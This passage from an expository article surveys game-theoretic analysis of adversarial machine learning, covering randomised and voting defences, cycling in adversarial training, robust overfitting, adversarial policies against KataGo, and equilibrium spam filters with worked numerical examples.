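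Fixing the draw for each user prevents this, but the user can now learn which classifier they face. In the three-point example, an attacker with a class −1 input first moves it to −1. If that fails, the user must have the right classifier, and moving the input to 1 will succeed. The risk after two attempts is therefore 1, compared with 0.875 if the defender draws afresh each time. The attacker may also open several accounts. A separate draw for each user still has some value against an attack copied to many people, since it won't work on all of them. However, two users can get different labels for the same input.

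Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness for everybody, which makes the defence deterministic. They did this for three published defences and attacked the random and fixed versions with PGD on CIFAR-10. Randomised smoothing lost almost no robust accuracy once it used about five noisy copies. A defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, also lost almost none. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to do this, lost more. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns and 67% with one.

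Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the deterministic DiffPure keeps most of its robustness, but 21 percentage points is a large loss. Some of the lost robustness may never have been real, because random noise also makes attacks harder to run. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for this by fixing one random draw and confirming that the attack succeeds against it, since an attack that fails even then probably isn't working.

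A defender can also draw several classifiers once, keep them, and classify each input by majority vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that with enough draws, this deterministic classifier has an adversarial loss close to a value that depends on the randomised classifier's performance. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of altered inputs the attacker can choose from, because the chance of a misleading vote on any one of them shrinks exponentially as draws are added. For images, the logarithm can still be large. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, and the natural logarithm of 17^3072 is about 8,700.

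Voting also works only if a random draw is right more than half the time at every position the attacker can reach. If each draw is right 60% of the time, a large vote is almost always right and retrying gains the attacker nothing, but at any position where that falls to 40%, the vote is almost always wrong. In the three-point example, an odd number of draws always contains more copies of one classifier than of the other, so the vote matches that classifier everywhere and has an adversarial risk of 1.

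## Whether training reaches an equilibrium

An equilibrium strategy protects a defender only if someone can find it. Linear programming can solve a game with a table of eight defences, but nobody can tabulate every neural network against every perturbation. Defenders use adversarial training instead, which can fail to reach an equilibrium even when the classifiers are very simple and the game has a single robust solution.

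### Retraining that never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyse a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. The features are independent within each class, and each has its own *μ*, which is its average in class +1, while its average in class −1 is −*μ*. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if the size of *μ* is at most ε, because the attacker can then erase or reverse its average signal.

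In their model of adversarial training, the attacker and defender alternate indefinitely. The attacker plays a best response to the latest classifier, and the defender then trains a new classifier to the optimum on the altered data. Suppose a feature averages *μ* = 0.01 in class +1, the attacker's budget is 0.02, and the classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 in class +1, so its average there becomes −0.01. From this data, the defender learns that low values indicate class +1 and gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker now does the most damage by raising the feature, which brings its average in class +1 to 0.03, and the defender's weight becomes positive again.

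Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature either switches sign or becomes zero in the next round. The classifier never converges if the data contain enough such features, the perturbation budget is more than twice their averages, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

Yet the game has a pure equilibrium. The attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which brings its average to zero in both classes, and the defender ignores the feature. The defender can't gain by using a feature whose average is the same in both classes, and the attacker can't gain by moving a feature that the classifier ignores. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives no weight to any non-robust feature.

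Alternating best responses miss this equilibrium because the attacker has no reason to choose a shift of 0.01. Leaving ignored features alone is also a best response, but it gives the defender a reason to use them again. The mixed equilibrium of the spam game is fragile in the same way, because the provider has a reason to change its filters unless the attacker chooses between the two attacks with the right probabilities.

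Balcan and colleagues tested the two approaches on artificial data with 2,000 dimensions and a perturbation budget of 0.02. One feature matched the label 70% of the time and was too large for the attacker to reverse. The others were weak features with *μ* = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Each weak feature alone has the same sign as the label about 84% of the time, and together they identify the class almost perfectly.

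Alternating training gave 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss directly, using the exact formula for attacks on a linear classifier, gave 70% on both. No classifier, linear or not, can have a higher robust accuracy on this data, because an attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.01 and give these features the same distribution in both classes. Only the feature that is right 70% of the time then remains informative.

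They then trained linear classifiers to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, with a budget of 64/255. The defender took five gradient steps in each round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was around 80% with direct minimisation and about 20% with alternating training. But when the defender took only one gradient step per round, the two methods were similarly robust. With two steps, the robust accuracy of alternating training was 10% lower than with one, and with three it was almost 20% lower.

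There is a mathematical reason to expect this result. For a linear classifier, the gradient at the attacked inputs is also the gradient of the worst-case loss (except at kinks, where Danskin's theorem gives no single gradient), so the two methods are the same when the defender takes one step per round. If the defender takes more steps, it keeps fitting an attack that is no longer the best response to the updated classifier. Standard adversarial training computes a new attack for every step, so the result has little bearing on it. The result is more relevant to an operator who collects last month's evasive spam and trains a new filter on it until the loss stops falling.

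Small steps don't guarantee convergence either. Suppose the loss is *θδ*, where the defender chooses any number *θ* and the attacker any number *δ*. The equilibrium is at *θ* = *δ* = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, *θ* falls by 0.1*δ* and *δ* rises by 0.1*θ* each round. Starting from *θ* = 1 and *δ* = 0, the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and keeps spiralling outward, with its distance from the equilibrium growing by about 0.5% per round. Adversarial training avoids this spiral because the attacker takes several steps for each of the defender's. If *δ* must lie between −1 and 1 and the attacker always chooses the worst value for the defender, *θ* moves steadily towards zero and then oscillates within 0.1 of it.

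### Responding to the whole history

One remedy for cycling is to respond to everything the opponent has done so far. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these averages approach an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

A defender in Balcan and colleagues' game could do something similar by training on the altered data from all earlier rounds. The weak feature averages −0.01 after a downward attack and 0.03 after an upward one. These averages cancel in the pooled data when three quarters of the past attacks have been downward, so the defender then has no reason to give the feature positive or negative weight.

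Letting the players cycle and averaging their choices afterwards doesn't necessarily produce an equilibrium. In the spam game, the best-response cycle uses each filter half the time. A provider who mixed the filters equally would have an error rate of 30% under attack 1 and 40% under attack 2, so the worst-case error rate would be 40%, compared with 35% at the equilibrium.

The learning rule in Roth's proof of the minimax theorem does better. It is a no-regret learning rule, where regret is a player's average loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the defender uses such a rule and the attacker plays a best response in every round, the worst-case loss of the defender's average mixture exceeds the value of the game by no more than the regret. With two filters, Roth's bound guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the equilibrium rate after about 28,000 rounds.

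That guarantee applies to the players' strategies averaged over all rounds and may not hold for their mixed strategies in the final round. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras showed in 2018 that when both players use a widely used family of no-regret rules, their strategies can keep cycling around the equilibrium.

A defender with a linear classifier can use the average of the weights from all rounds. The worst-case hinge loss is convex in the weights, so the averaged classifier's worst-case loss is no higher than the average worst-case loss over the rounds. Neural networks lack this convexity, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. The defender would instead have to store the networks from all rounds and draw one at random for each input. This is a mixed strategy and, like other mixtures, is vulnerable to repeated attempts. The no-regret bound would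 also require an accurate best response from the attacker in every round, which PGD can't guarantee.

### The difficulty of min-max problems

Probably no efficient method can always find an equilibrium for losses as irregular as those of neural networks. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) compares min-max problems with ordinary minimisation. If the loss is convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's, gradient methods reach an approximate equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps. Without these properties, an equilibrium may not exist.

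Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of the loss (*x* − *y*)², where the defender chooses *x* and the attacker chooses *y*, both between 0 and 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender copies the choice and loses nothing. If the defender commits first, the best choice is 1/2, and the attacker answers with 0 or 1 for a loss of 1/4. Because the order of play matters, the game has no pure equilibrium. They also prove that even deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard in general.

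A weaker target is the local equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than a small amount by moving a short distance. If the loss is smooth and the distance is short enough, a local equilibrium always exists. Finding one is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution but that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a finite general-sum game is equally hard.

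Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't rest on any unproven assumption. To find a local equilibrium, an algorithm that can only query the loss and its gradient at chosen points may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. By contrast, gradient descent can find an approximate local minimum with a number of queries that doesn't depend on the dimension.

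When gradient descent minimizes a single loss, every sufficiently small step lowers that loss. The loss has a minimum, so the steps must eventually stop lowering it by much, and the algorithm has then reached an approximate stationary point. In a min-max problem, the defender's steps lower the loss and the attacker's raise it, so the loss doesn't measure progress. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) draws this contrast and connects it with the tendency of min-max algorithms to cycle.

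Bernasconi and Castiglioni also prove that finding a local equilibrium remains PPAD-hard when each player chooses numbers between 0 and 1 independently of the other. The 2020 hardness proof covered only games in which each player's choice limits what the other may choose. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) gave a simpler and stronger proof, but for the same kind of game. An attacker on an image classifier has the same pixel budget whatever the network's parameters are, so adversarial training could still have belonged to an easier class of problems.

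These theorems are about the worst case. The proofs construct loss functions that encode other hard problems, and the losses of real networks on real images may be much easier. A defender also doesn't strictly need an equilibrium. A classifier with low adversarial risk is good enough, and finding one is a minimisation problem, though the function is hard to evaluate. A local equilibrium would rule out gains only from small moves, so an attacker might still find a damaging perturbation elsewhere in the permitted set.

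### An attacker who maximises the wrong quantity

Even a perfect solution of the training problem could leave a classifier vulnerable, because an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss a perturbation that would cause an error. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error count, so the defender can safely minimise it, knowing that a low value guarantees few errors. Robey and colleagues point out that maximising it does not guarantee the attacker any errors, since the bound can rise while the count stays at zero.

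They illustrate this with two outputs an attacker might be able to cause. In a version with ten classes, the first output gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The classifier is very unsure but right, and its cross-entropy is 2.21. The second output gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The classifier is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first output and fails to cause an error. The difference grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a correct answer can have a loss close to 6.9, while the loss in the second case stays near 0.7.

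The permitted input that maximizes cross-entropy can be classified correctly while another permitted input is misclassified, but only with three or more classes. With two, cross-entropy rises whenever the correct label's lead over the wrong one shrinks, so if any permitted input is misclassified, the input that exactly maximizes cross-entropy is too.

Robey and colleagues propose giving the players different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker searches for the perturbation that maximizes that class's score minus the correct class's score, then uses the perturbation with the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the classifier is wrong. If it isn't, and the searches were exact, no permitted perturbation can cause an error. The defender then lowers the cross-entropy on the altered image as usual.

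They call this a non-zero-sum game because the players no longer optimise the same function. But the attacker still wants errors and the defender still wants to avoid them, so their conflict hasn't changed. The new method can also still get stuck at local peaks, and on CIFAR-10 it needs nine searches per image instead of one.

The method works well as an attack. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps on nine leading models from RobustBench, and it gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, although AutoAttack ran for longer and used more starting points. One of AutoAttack's components, which also targets particular wrong classes, did as well or slightly better with 30 steps. Good attackers had therefore already stopped relying on cross-entropy alone, and Robey and colleagues' argument helps to explain why they were right.

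For training, they compared the method with PGD and with TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training that change the defender's loss. All used the same medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks they tried. The best checkpoint is the network that did best on separate validation data during training, and the last is the network at the end of training.

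| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| Separate objectives, 10 steps | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| Separate objectives, 20 steps | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the last checkpoint, the method with separate objectives leads PGD by nearly 5 percentage points in robust accuracy with the same number of attack steps. At the best checkpoint, the lead is 0.7 points, and MART does better than both. The 20-step version leads MART by about half a point, but it uses twice as many steps and runs nine searches in each. A defender who keeps the best checkpoint therefore gains little robustness from the new objectives. However, the 10-step version correctly classifies 85.4% of unaltered images at that checkpoint, compared with 83.7% for PGD and 78.8% for MART.

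### Robust overfitting

The older methods lose accuracy between the two checkpoints because of robust overfitting. As adversarial training continues, the classifier withstands more attacks on its training images but fewer on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ budgets. The finding surprised researchers because ordinary training of large networks can usually continue for as long as computing resources allow without much harm to accuracy on new data.

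An equilibrium for a finite sample of training images isn't necessarily an equilibrium for new images, and training can get closer to the equilibrium for the sample while moving away from the one for new images.

A linear classifier shows how this can destroy robustness while leaving ordinary accuracy almost intact. Suppose one feature always equals the label and has a weight of 1, and the attacker's budget is 0.3 per feature, so the worst-case margin is 0.7. Suppose there are also 3,000 features of pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and training gives each a weight of 0.001, with signs that match one training image. The margin on that image rises by about 2.4, and the attacker can use the noise features to reduce it by only 0.3 × 3,000 × 0.001 = 0.9, so the image's worst-case loss falls. On a new image, the noise weights mostly cancel and change the margin by around 0.05. The attacker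 can still use them to reduce the margin by 0.9, which is more than the 0.7 available, and so can change the predicted label.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in neural networks. Some test images that were robust at the best checkpoint had become vulnerable by the last one. The last network still classified them correctly without an attack, but they were much more sensitive to perturbations. In the paper's theoretical model, this happens because the network memorises noise, which the attacker can exploit even though the network has also learned the useful features.

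Other explanations concern the data and the network. *Does Order Matter* (2026) surveys work showing that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even for simple data. It also covers work that attributes the difficulty to what networks of a given size can represent. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) cites earlier studies that blame noisy labels or uneven losses across images, and adds an explanation based on how features relate to classes. It also shows that the effect on CIFAR-10 is much weaker with a budget of 2/255 than with larger ones.

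Under some conditions, a network can fit its training data without this harm. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves this for a two-layer transformer when the useful signal is strong enough compared with the noise and the perturbation stays below a certain size, beyond which the result fails. That limit fits the finding about budgets, although the theory covers a far simpler network than the ones in use.

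Robey and colleagues instead conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using cross-entropy for the attacker. With PGD training, they found that robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined. They saw no such decline when the attacker and defender had separate objectives. However, they tested only one type of network on one dataset, and robust accuracy for the version with five attack steps still fell from 43.9% to 42.6% under a 40-step PGD attack. The surrogate may well contribute to overfitting, but the linear example shows that overfitting can also occur with an exact attack and only two classes, where maximising the surrogate finds every error.

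The practical remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues found that stopping at the best checkpoint matched the gains from almost all the algorithmic improvements published up to then. They also tried regularisation and data augmentation, but neither by itself improved significantly on early stopping. The defender therefore gets the most robust network by stopping before the training problem is fully solved. Later models train on very large numbers of synthetic images, which reduces the difference between the training sample and the distribution it comes from.

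### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go lacks several of these complications. It is a zero-sum game with fixed rules, a program can generate unlimited training games by playing against itself, and training can use the result of a game directly instead of a surrogate. Because Go is finite, it has optimal strategies. A player who followed one and took each colour equally often would score at least 50% on average against any opponent. Idealised versions of self-play, such as fictitious play, provably approach such a strategy.

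Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how close the strongest public program, KataGo, had come to equilibrium. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and more "visits" mean a more thorough search for each move. The researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary program to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not inspect its parameters, and it could only make legal moves.

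The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

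The researchers repeated the attack on the protected version and found a different weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of games against the ordinary version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on powerful home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

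The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it easily. This explains how self-play could miss the weakness it exploits. A program that plays against copies of itself practises the positions that strong players create, but a guarantee against every opponent also has to cover positions that only a bad player would try to reach. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server.

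KataGo's developers responded with a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions containing such rings, and they later raised this share. The original adversary stopped winning, but adversaries trained further against the new versions succeeded again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued these tests and tried two more defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

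| Version under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

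All of these adversaries capture a ring of stones, but the rings differ in size, position or the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say a person who understands the trick can handle all the variants about equally well. They also found a different attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

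Over the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo generally beat all the earlier adversaries, given enough search. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to keeping games from every previous round in the training data. KataGo therefore avoided the failure Balcan and colleagues describe, in which a model loses one defence while learning another, but it remained vulnerable to the next variant of the same attack.

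Retraining did increase the compute needed for an attack. A separate adversary, which had not been trained against the intermediate versions, beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the final version's total training compute. At 4,096 visits, the same adversary won only 4%. The adversary from the ninth round did much better at higher visit counts, but training it took 26% as much compute as training KataGo, and most of KataGo's compute had gone into learning to play Go well.

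Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks, since learning to resist any fixed attack took little computing. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing over the nine rounds as learning to resist them. They also point to methods designed to approach an equilibrium. Policy-space response oracles, for example, keep a population of strategies, compute a mixture over it, and train each new strategy against that mixture, much as fictitious play responds to the whole history. DeepNash approximates an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree far larger than that of Go. Tseng and colleagues did not test either method on Go, so their experiments do not show whether these methods would have found the ring attack without being shown it.

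## Attackers with their own costs, aims and beliefs

In Go, one player's win is exactly the other's loss, but few attackers elsewhere are so directly opposed to their targets. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, give the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details and a mail provider that wants to catch spam while almost never blocking a legitimate message. The fraudster gains nothing when the filter blocks an innocent email. Changing a message also takes effort or loses sales, and a fraudster will give up if this outweighs what a delivered message brings in.

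A min-max classifier may sacrifice accuracy to stop attacks that real attackers would never make. If the attacker instead has its own payoffs in the game, the defender can prepare for the attacks that a rational opponent would choose.

### A spammer who counts the cost

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigns a cost to each change a spammer makes to a message and a value to getting the message past the filter. The filter uses naive Bayes. It scores each feature by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks the message if the total score is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth.

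Suppose, for illustration, that delivery is worth 2 and the spammer has three options:

- misspelling a word lowers the score by 2 and costs 1
- adding ordinary words lowers it by 1.5 and costs 0.5
- removing the link to the shop lowers it by 4 and costs 5

If a message scores just under 3 points above the threshold, the spammer misspells the word and adds ordinary words, at a cost of 1.5. If it scores just under 6 points above, the cheapest disguise is to misspell the word and remove the link, at a cost of 6. That isn't worth it to the spammer, who sends the message unaltered and lets the filter block it. A perturbation budget can't describe this behaviour well, because it permits or forbids a change regardless of what the attacker gains from it.

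Finding the lowest-cost disguise is NP-hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues solve the problem quickly to any desired precision by rounding the scores. They then compute the defender's best response, a classifier that accounts for the changes this spammer would make. In their spam experiments, this classifier could greatly outperform a filter trained in the standard way.

They stop after these two moves instead of looking for an equilibrium, partly because there are so many strategies. Five yes-or-no features give 32 possible messages, which can be labelled in 2³² ways, so there are more than four billion possible classifiers. They prove that an equilibrium exists if each change either has a fixed cost or is impossible, but computing it requires the exact probability of every message. They also object that equilibrium strategies assume an opponent who plays optimally, which they call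 "highly unrealistic" here. Standard game theory, they add, gives no guidance when the opponent doesn't play that way.

### A screening game

An invented game shows what can go wrong. A defender can screen each input, which lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and stops any attack. An unscreened attack lowers the defender's payoff by 5. The attacker gains 4 from an unscreened attack, loses 2 if the defender catches it, and gets 0 by not attacking.

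| | Attack | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | defender pays 1, attacker loses 2 | defender pays 1, attacker gets 0 |
| Don't screen | defender pays 5, attacker gains 4 | defender pays 0, attacker gets 0 |

There is no pure equilibrium. If the defender always screens, the attacker abstains, so the defender would rather save the cost of screening. If the defender never screens, the attacker attacks, so the defender would rather screen.

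In the mixed equilibrium, each player makes the other indifferent between acting and not acting. If the defender screens with probability *s*, an attack earns 4(1 − *s*) − 2*s* on average, which is zero when *s* = 2/3. If the attacker attacks with probability *a*, not screening costs the defender 5*a* on average, which equals the cost of screening when *a* = 1/5. The defender's expected cost is then 1.

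Now suppose the attacker's true gain is 8. With a screening rate of 2/3, an attack earns 8 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 on average, so the attacker always attacks. The defender's expected cost rises to 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 5 = 7/3, whereas constant screening would still have cost 1.

The equilibrium strategy can fail even if the defender has the payoffs right. At a screening rate of 2/3, an attacker whose gain is 4 averages zero whether or not it attacks. It can therefore attack every time without doing worse, and the defender's expected loss is again 7/3. This couldn't happen in a zero-sum game, because an attacker who is indifferent between two attacks causes the defender the same loss with both. A general-sum equilibrium strategy lacks that guarantee. The min-max strategy in this game is to screen every input, which limits the defender's loss to 1 whatever the attacker does. The expected loss is also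 1 when both sides play their equilibrium strategies, so the defender who chooses the equilibrium strategy takes on extra risk for no reduction in expected loss.

The example also shows why errors about the attacker matter so much. In a mixed equilibrium of this kind, each player's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs. If the attacker's gain is 8 and both players know it, the defender screens at a rate of 4/5 and the attacker still attacks with probability 1/5. The right screening rate depends entirely on the attacker's gain and loss, which the defender is least likely to know.

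### Committing first

The defender can do better by announcing a screening rate and sticking to it. If the rate is slightly above 2/3, an attacker whose gain is 4 expects to lose by attacking and so abstains. The defender's expected loss then falls from 1 to about 0.67 per input, all of it from screening. Committing first is never an advantage in a zero-sum game, but it is here because deterring attacks benefits the defender without an equal loss to the attacker.

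Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, apply this order of play to spam filtering. The provider chooses a filter, and the sender takes it into account when writing new messages. If *w* is the filter, *x′* the altered data, and *C*_D and *C*_A the costs of the defender and attacker, the defender's problem is

$$\min_{w}\; C_D\bigl(w,\,x'(w)\bigr), \qquad x'(w)\in\arg\min_{x'}\; C_A(w,x').$$

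Unlike in the min-max objective, the attacker minimises its own cost instead of maximising the defender's. The solution may depend on how the attacker breaks ties. At a screening rate of exactly 2/3, for example, the defender's cost is 2/3 if the indifferent attacker abstains and 7/3 if it attacks.

This order of play fits an attacker who can inspect the filter. Brückner and colleagues consider this assumption pessimistic because mail services and credit card companies don't publish full details of their security measures. In the researchers' own game, the provider and the sender choose simultaneously.

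### Spam filters at equilibrium

If players move simultaneously and the game has several equilibria, the provider may prepare for one while the sender plays another, and the costs can be arbitrarily high for both. Brückner and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that guarantee exactly one equilibrium. An earlier paper by Brückner and Scheffer had claimed such a result, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof.

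Their main example, Nash logistic regression, uses a linear filter that marks a message as spam if *w*·*x* is positive. The sender chooses an altered version *x*ᵢ′ of each of the *n* training messages. With equal weight on every message, the two players minimise

$$C_D=\frac1n\sum_i \ell(y_i\,w\cdot x_i')+\frac{\rho_D}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

$$C_A=\frac1n\sum_i \ell(-\,w\cdot x_i')+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert^2,$$

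where *y* is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and ℓ(*z*) = ln(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is the logistic loss, which is small when *z* is large and positive. The penalty *ρ*_D discourages large weights in the filter, and *ρ*_A is the price of altering a message.

The sender here stands for everyone who sends email, including honest people, and wants every message to get through. The players' interests conflict over spam but agree over legitimate mail, so the game would not be zero-sum even if altering messages were free.

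At least one equilibrium exists if both loss functions are convex, the penalties are strongly convex (they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere), and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. For a unique equilibrium, the two losses must also curve equally as the filter's score changes, which logistic losses do, and the penalties must be strong enough. In Nash logistic regression with equal weights, it is sufficient that

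$$\rho_D\,\rho_A\;\ge\;1.$$

The easier it is to alter messages, the more the provider has to restrict the filter's weights. Strong penalties keep the filter's weights close to zero and the messages close to their original form, which limits how sharply each player reacts to the other.

The researchers tested the condition by running two algorithms from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. When the condition held, all the runs reached the same equilibrium. They still did when the product of the penalties was a quarter of the required value. With much weaker penalties, some runs didn't converge or reached different equilibria.

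They then compared the equilibrium filter with ordinary logistic regression on four email collections. In a partly artificial test, the sender either left the messages unchanged or made the changes the equilibrium prescribes. The table gives the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam the filter blocks, and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

| Email collection | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Nash filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, altered mail | Nash filter, altered mail |
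|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' own mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007, a public test set | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter scored higher than the ordinary filter on altered mail in all four collections, but how much it lost on unaltered mail varied. On the email provider's data, it scored 0.033 lower on unaltered mail and 0.013 higher on altered mail, so its expected score is higher only if the probability that the sender adapts is above about 72%. On the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14%. The test may understate the ordinary filter's weakness, though, because the sender's changes were a best response to the Nash filter, not the ordinary one.

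A more realistic test used real changes in email over time. The researchers trained each filter on 400 old messages and tested it on later mail, divided into 20 periods for each collection. Nash logistic regression did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 of the 80 periods and significantly worse in 5. Compared with a worst-case filter, which assumed the spammer could delete any 25 words from each spam message, the counts were 57 and 5.

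The worst-case filter also lost to an ordinary support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, in 30 periods and beat it in 20. This is evidence that a zero-sum model can be too pessimistic, or can prepare a filter for the wrong attack. Like real spammers, the sender in the Nash model both adds and deletes words. On the email provider's data, this sender added about 23 words to the average spam message and deleted 31, but changed fewer than two words in the average legitimate one.

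These results don't show that spammers play equilibrium strategies. The spammers had not seen the filters in the study, and email also changes for ordinary reasons, such as new topics and senders. The Nash filter may have done well simply because it tolerates change. Its advantage was greatest with small training sets and shrank as they grew. It also took up to 150 times as long to train as the corresponding ordinary filter.

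### Random thresholds on the attacker's reward

The equilibrium of Brückner and colleagues is a single filter, but in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) found that a defender who may use any classifier generally has to randomise. In their game, a user is an attacker with probability *p* and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour *v* and receives a reward *R*(*v*), minus a penalty *c*_d if the defender detects it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus *c*_fa for each false alarm.

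Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. This fits a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it, but they acknowledge that it doesn't fit a spam filter, where a blocked message earns nothing.

They prove that the defender needs only threshold rules, each of which flags every pattern whose reward to the attacker is at least some value *t*. With 20 possible patterns there are 2²⁰ classifiers, about a million, but only 21 thresholds. The proof shows that at equilibrium, a more rewarding pattern is never less likely to be flagged, provided that ordinary users sometimes produce it. A random choice among thresholds can produce any set of detection probabilities with this property.

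Suppose there are three patterns, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and that ordinary users follow them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A fifth of users are attackers, detection costs an attacker 4, and a false alarm costs the defender 2. At equilibrium, the defender flags nothing half the time, only the third pattern a quarter of the time, and the second and third patterns a quarter of the time. The detection probabilities are therefore 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and the attacker's expected payoff is 1 for every pattern:

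$$1-0\;=\;2-4\cdot\tfrac14\;=\;3-4\cdot\tfrac12\;=\;1.$$

The attacker in turn has to make the defender indifferent about flagging the second and third patterns. It does so by using them 60% and 20% of the time, the same three-to-one ratio as ordinary users. It uses the first pattern the remaining 20% of the time. The attacker thus hides among ordinary users, but mainly where the rewards are high.

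This game keeps the zero-sum guarantee even though the players' payoffs don't add up to zero. The defender's loss from false alarms depends on the classifier and ordinary users, and the attacker can't affect it. Adding that loss to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing which attack is best. In the example, the defender's mixture has the same expected loss whichever pattern the attacker uses.

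The screening game has no such equivalent, because a caught attacker loses 2, which the defender doesn't gain. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the defender gains exactly what a detected attacker loses. They note that the same strategies remain in equilibrium if the defender's loss from an attack differs from the attacker's reward. But the defender's cost then varies with the attack, so the equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the equilibrium cost.

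### When a defence is worth its cost

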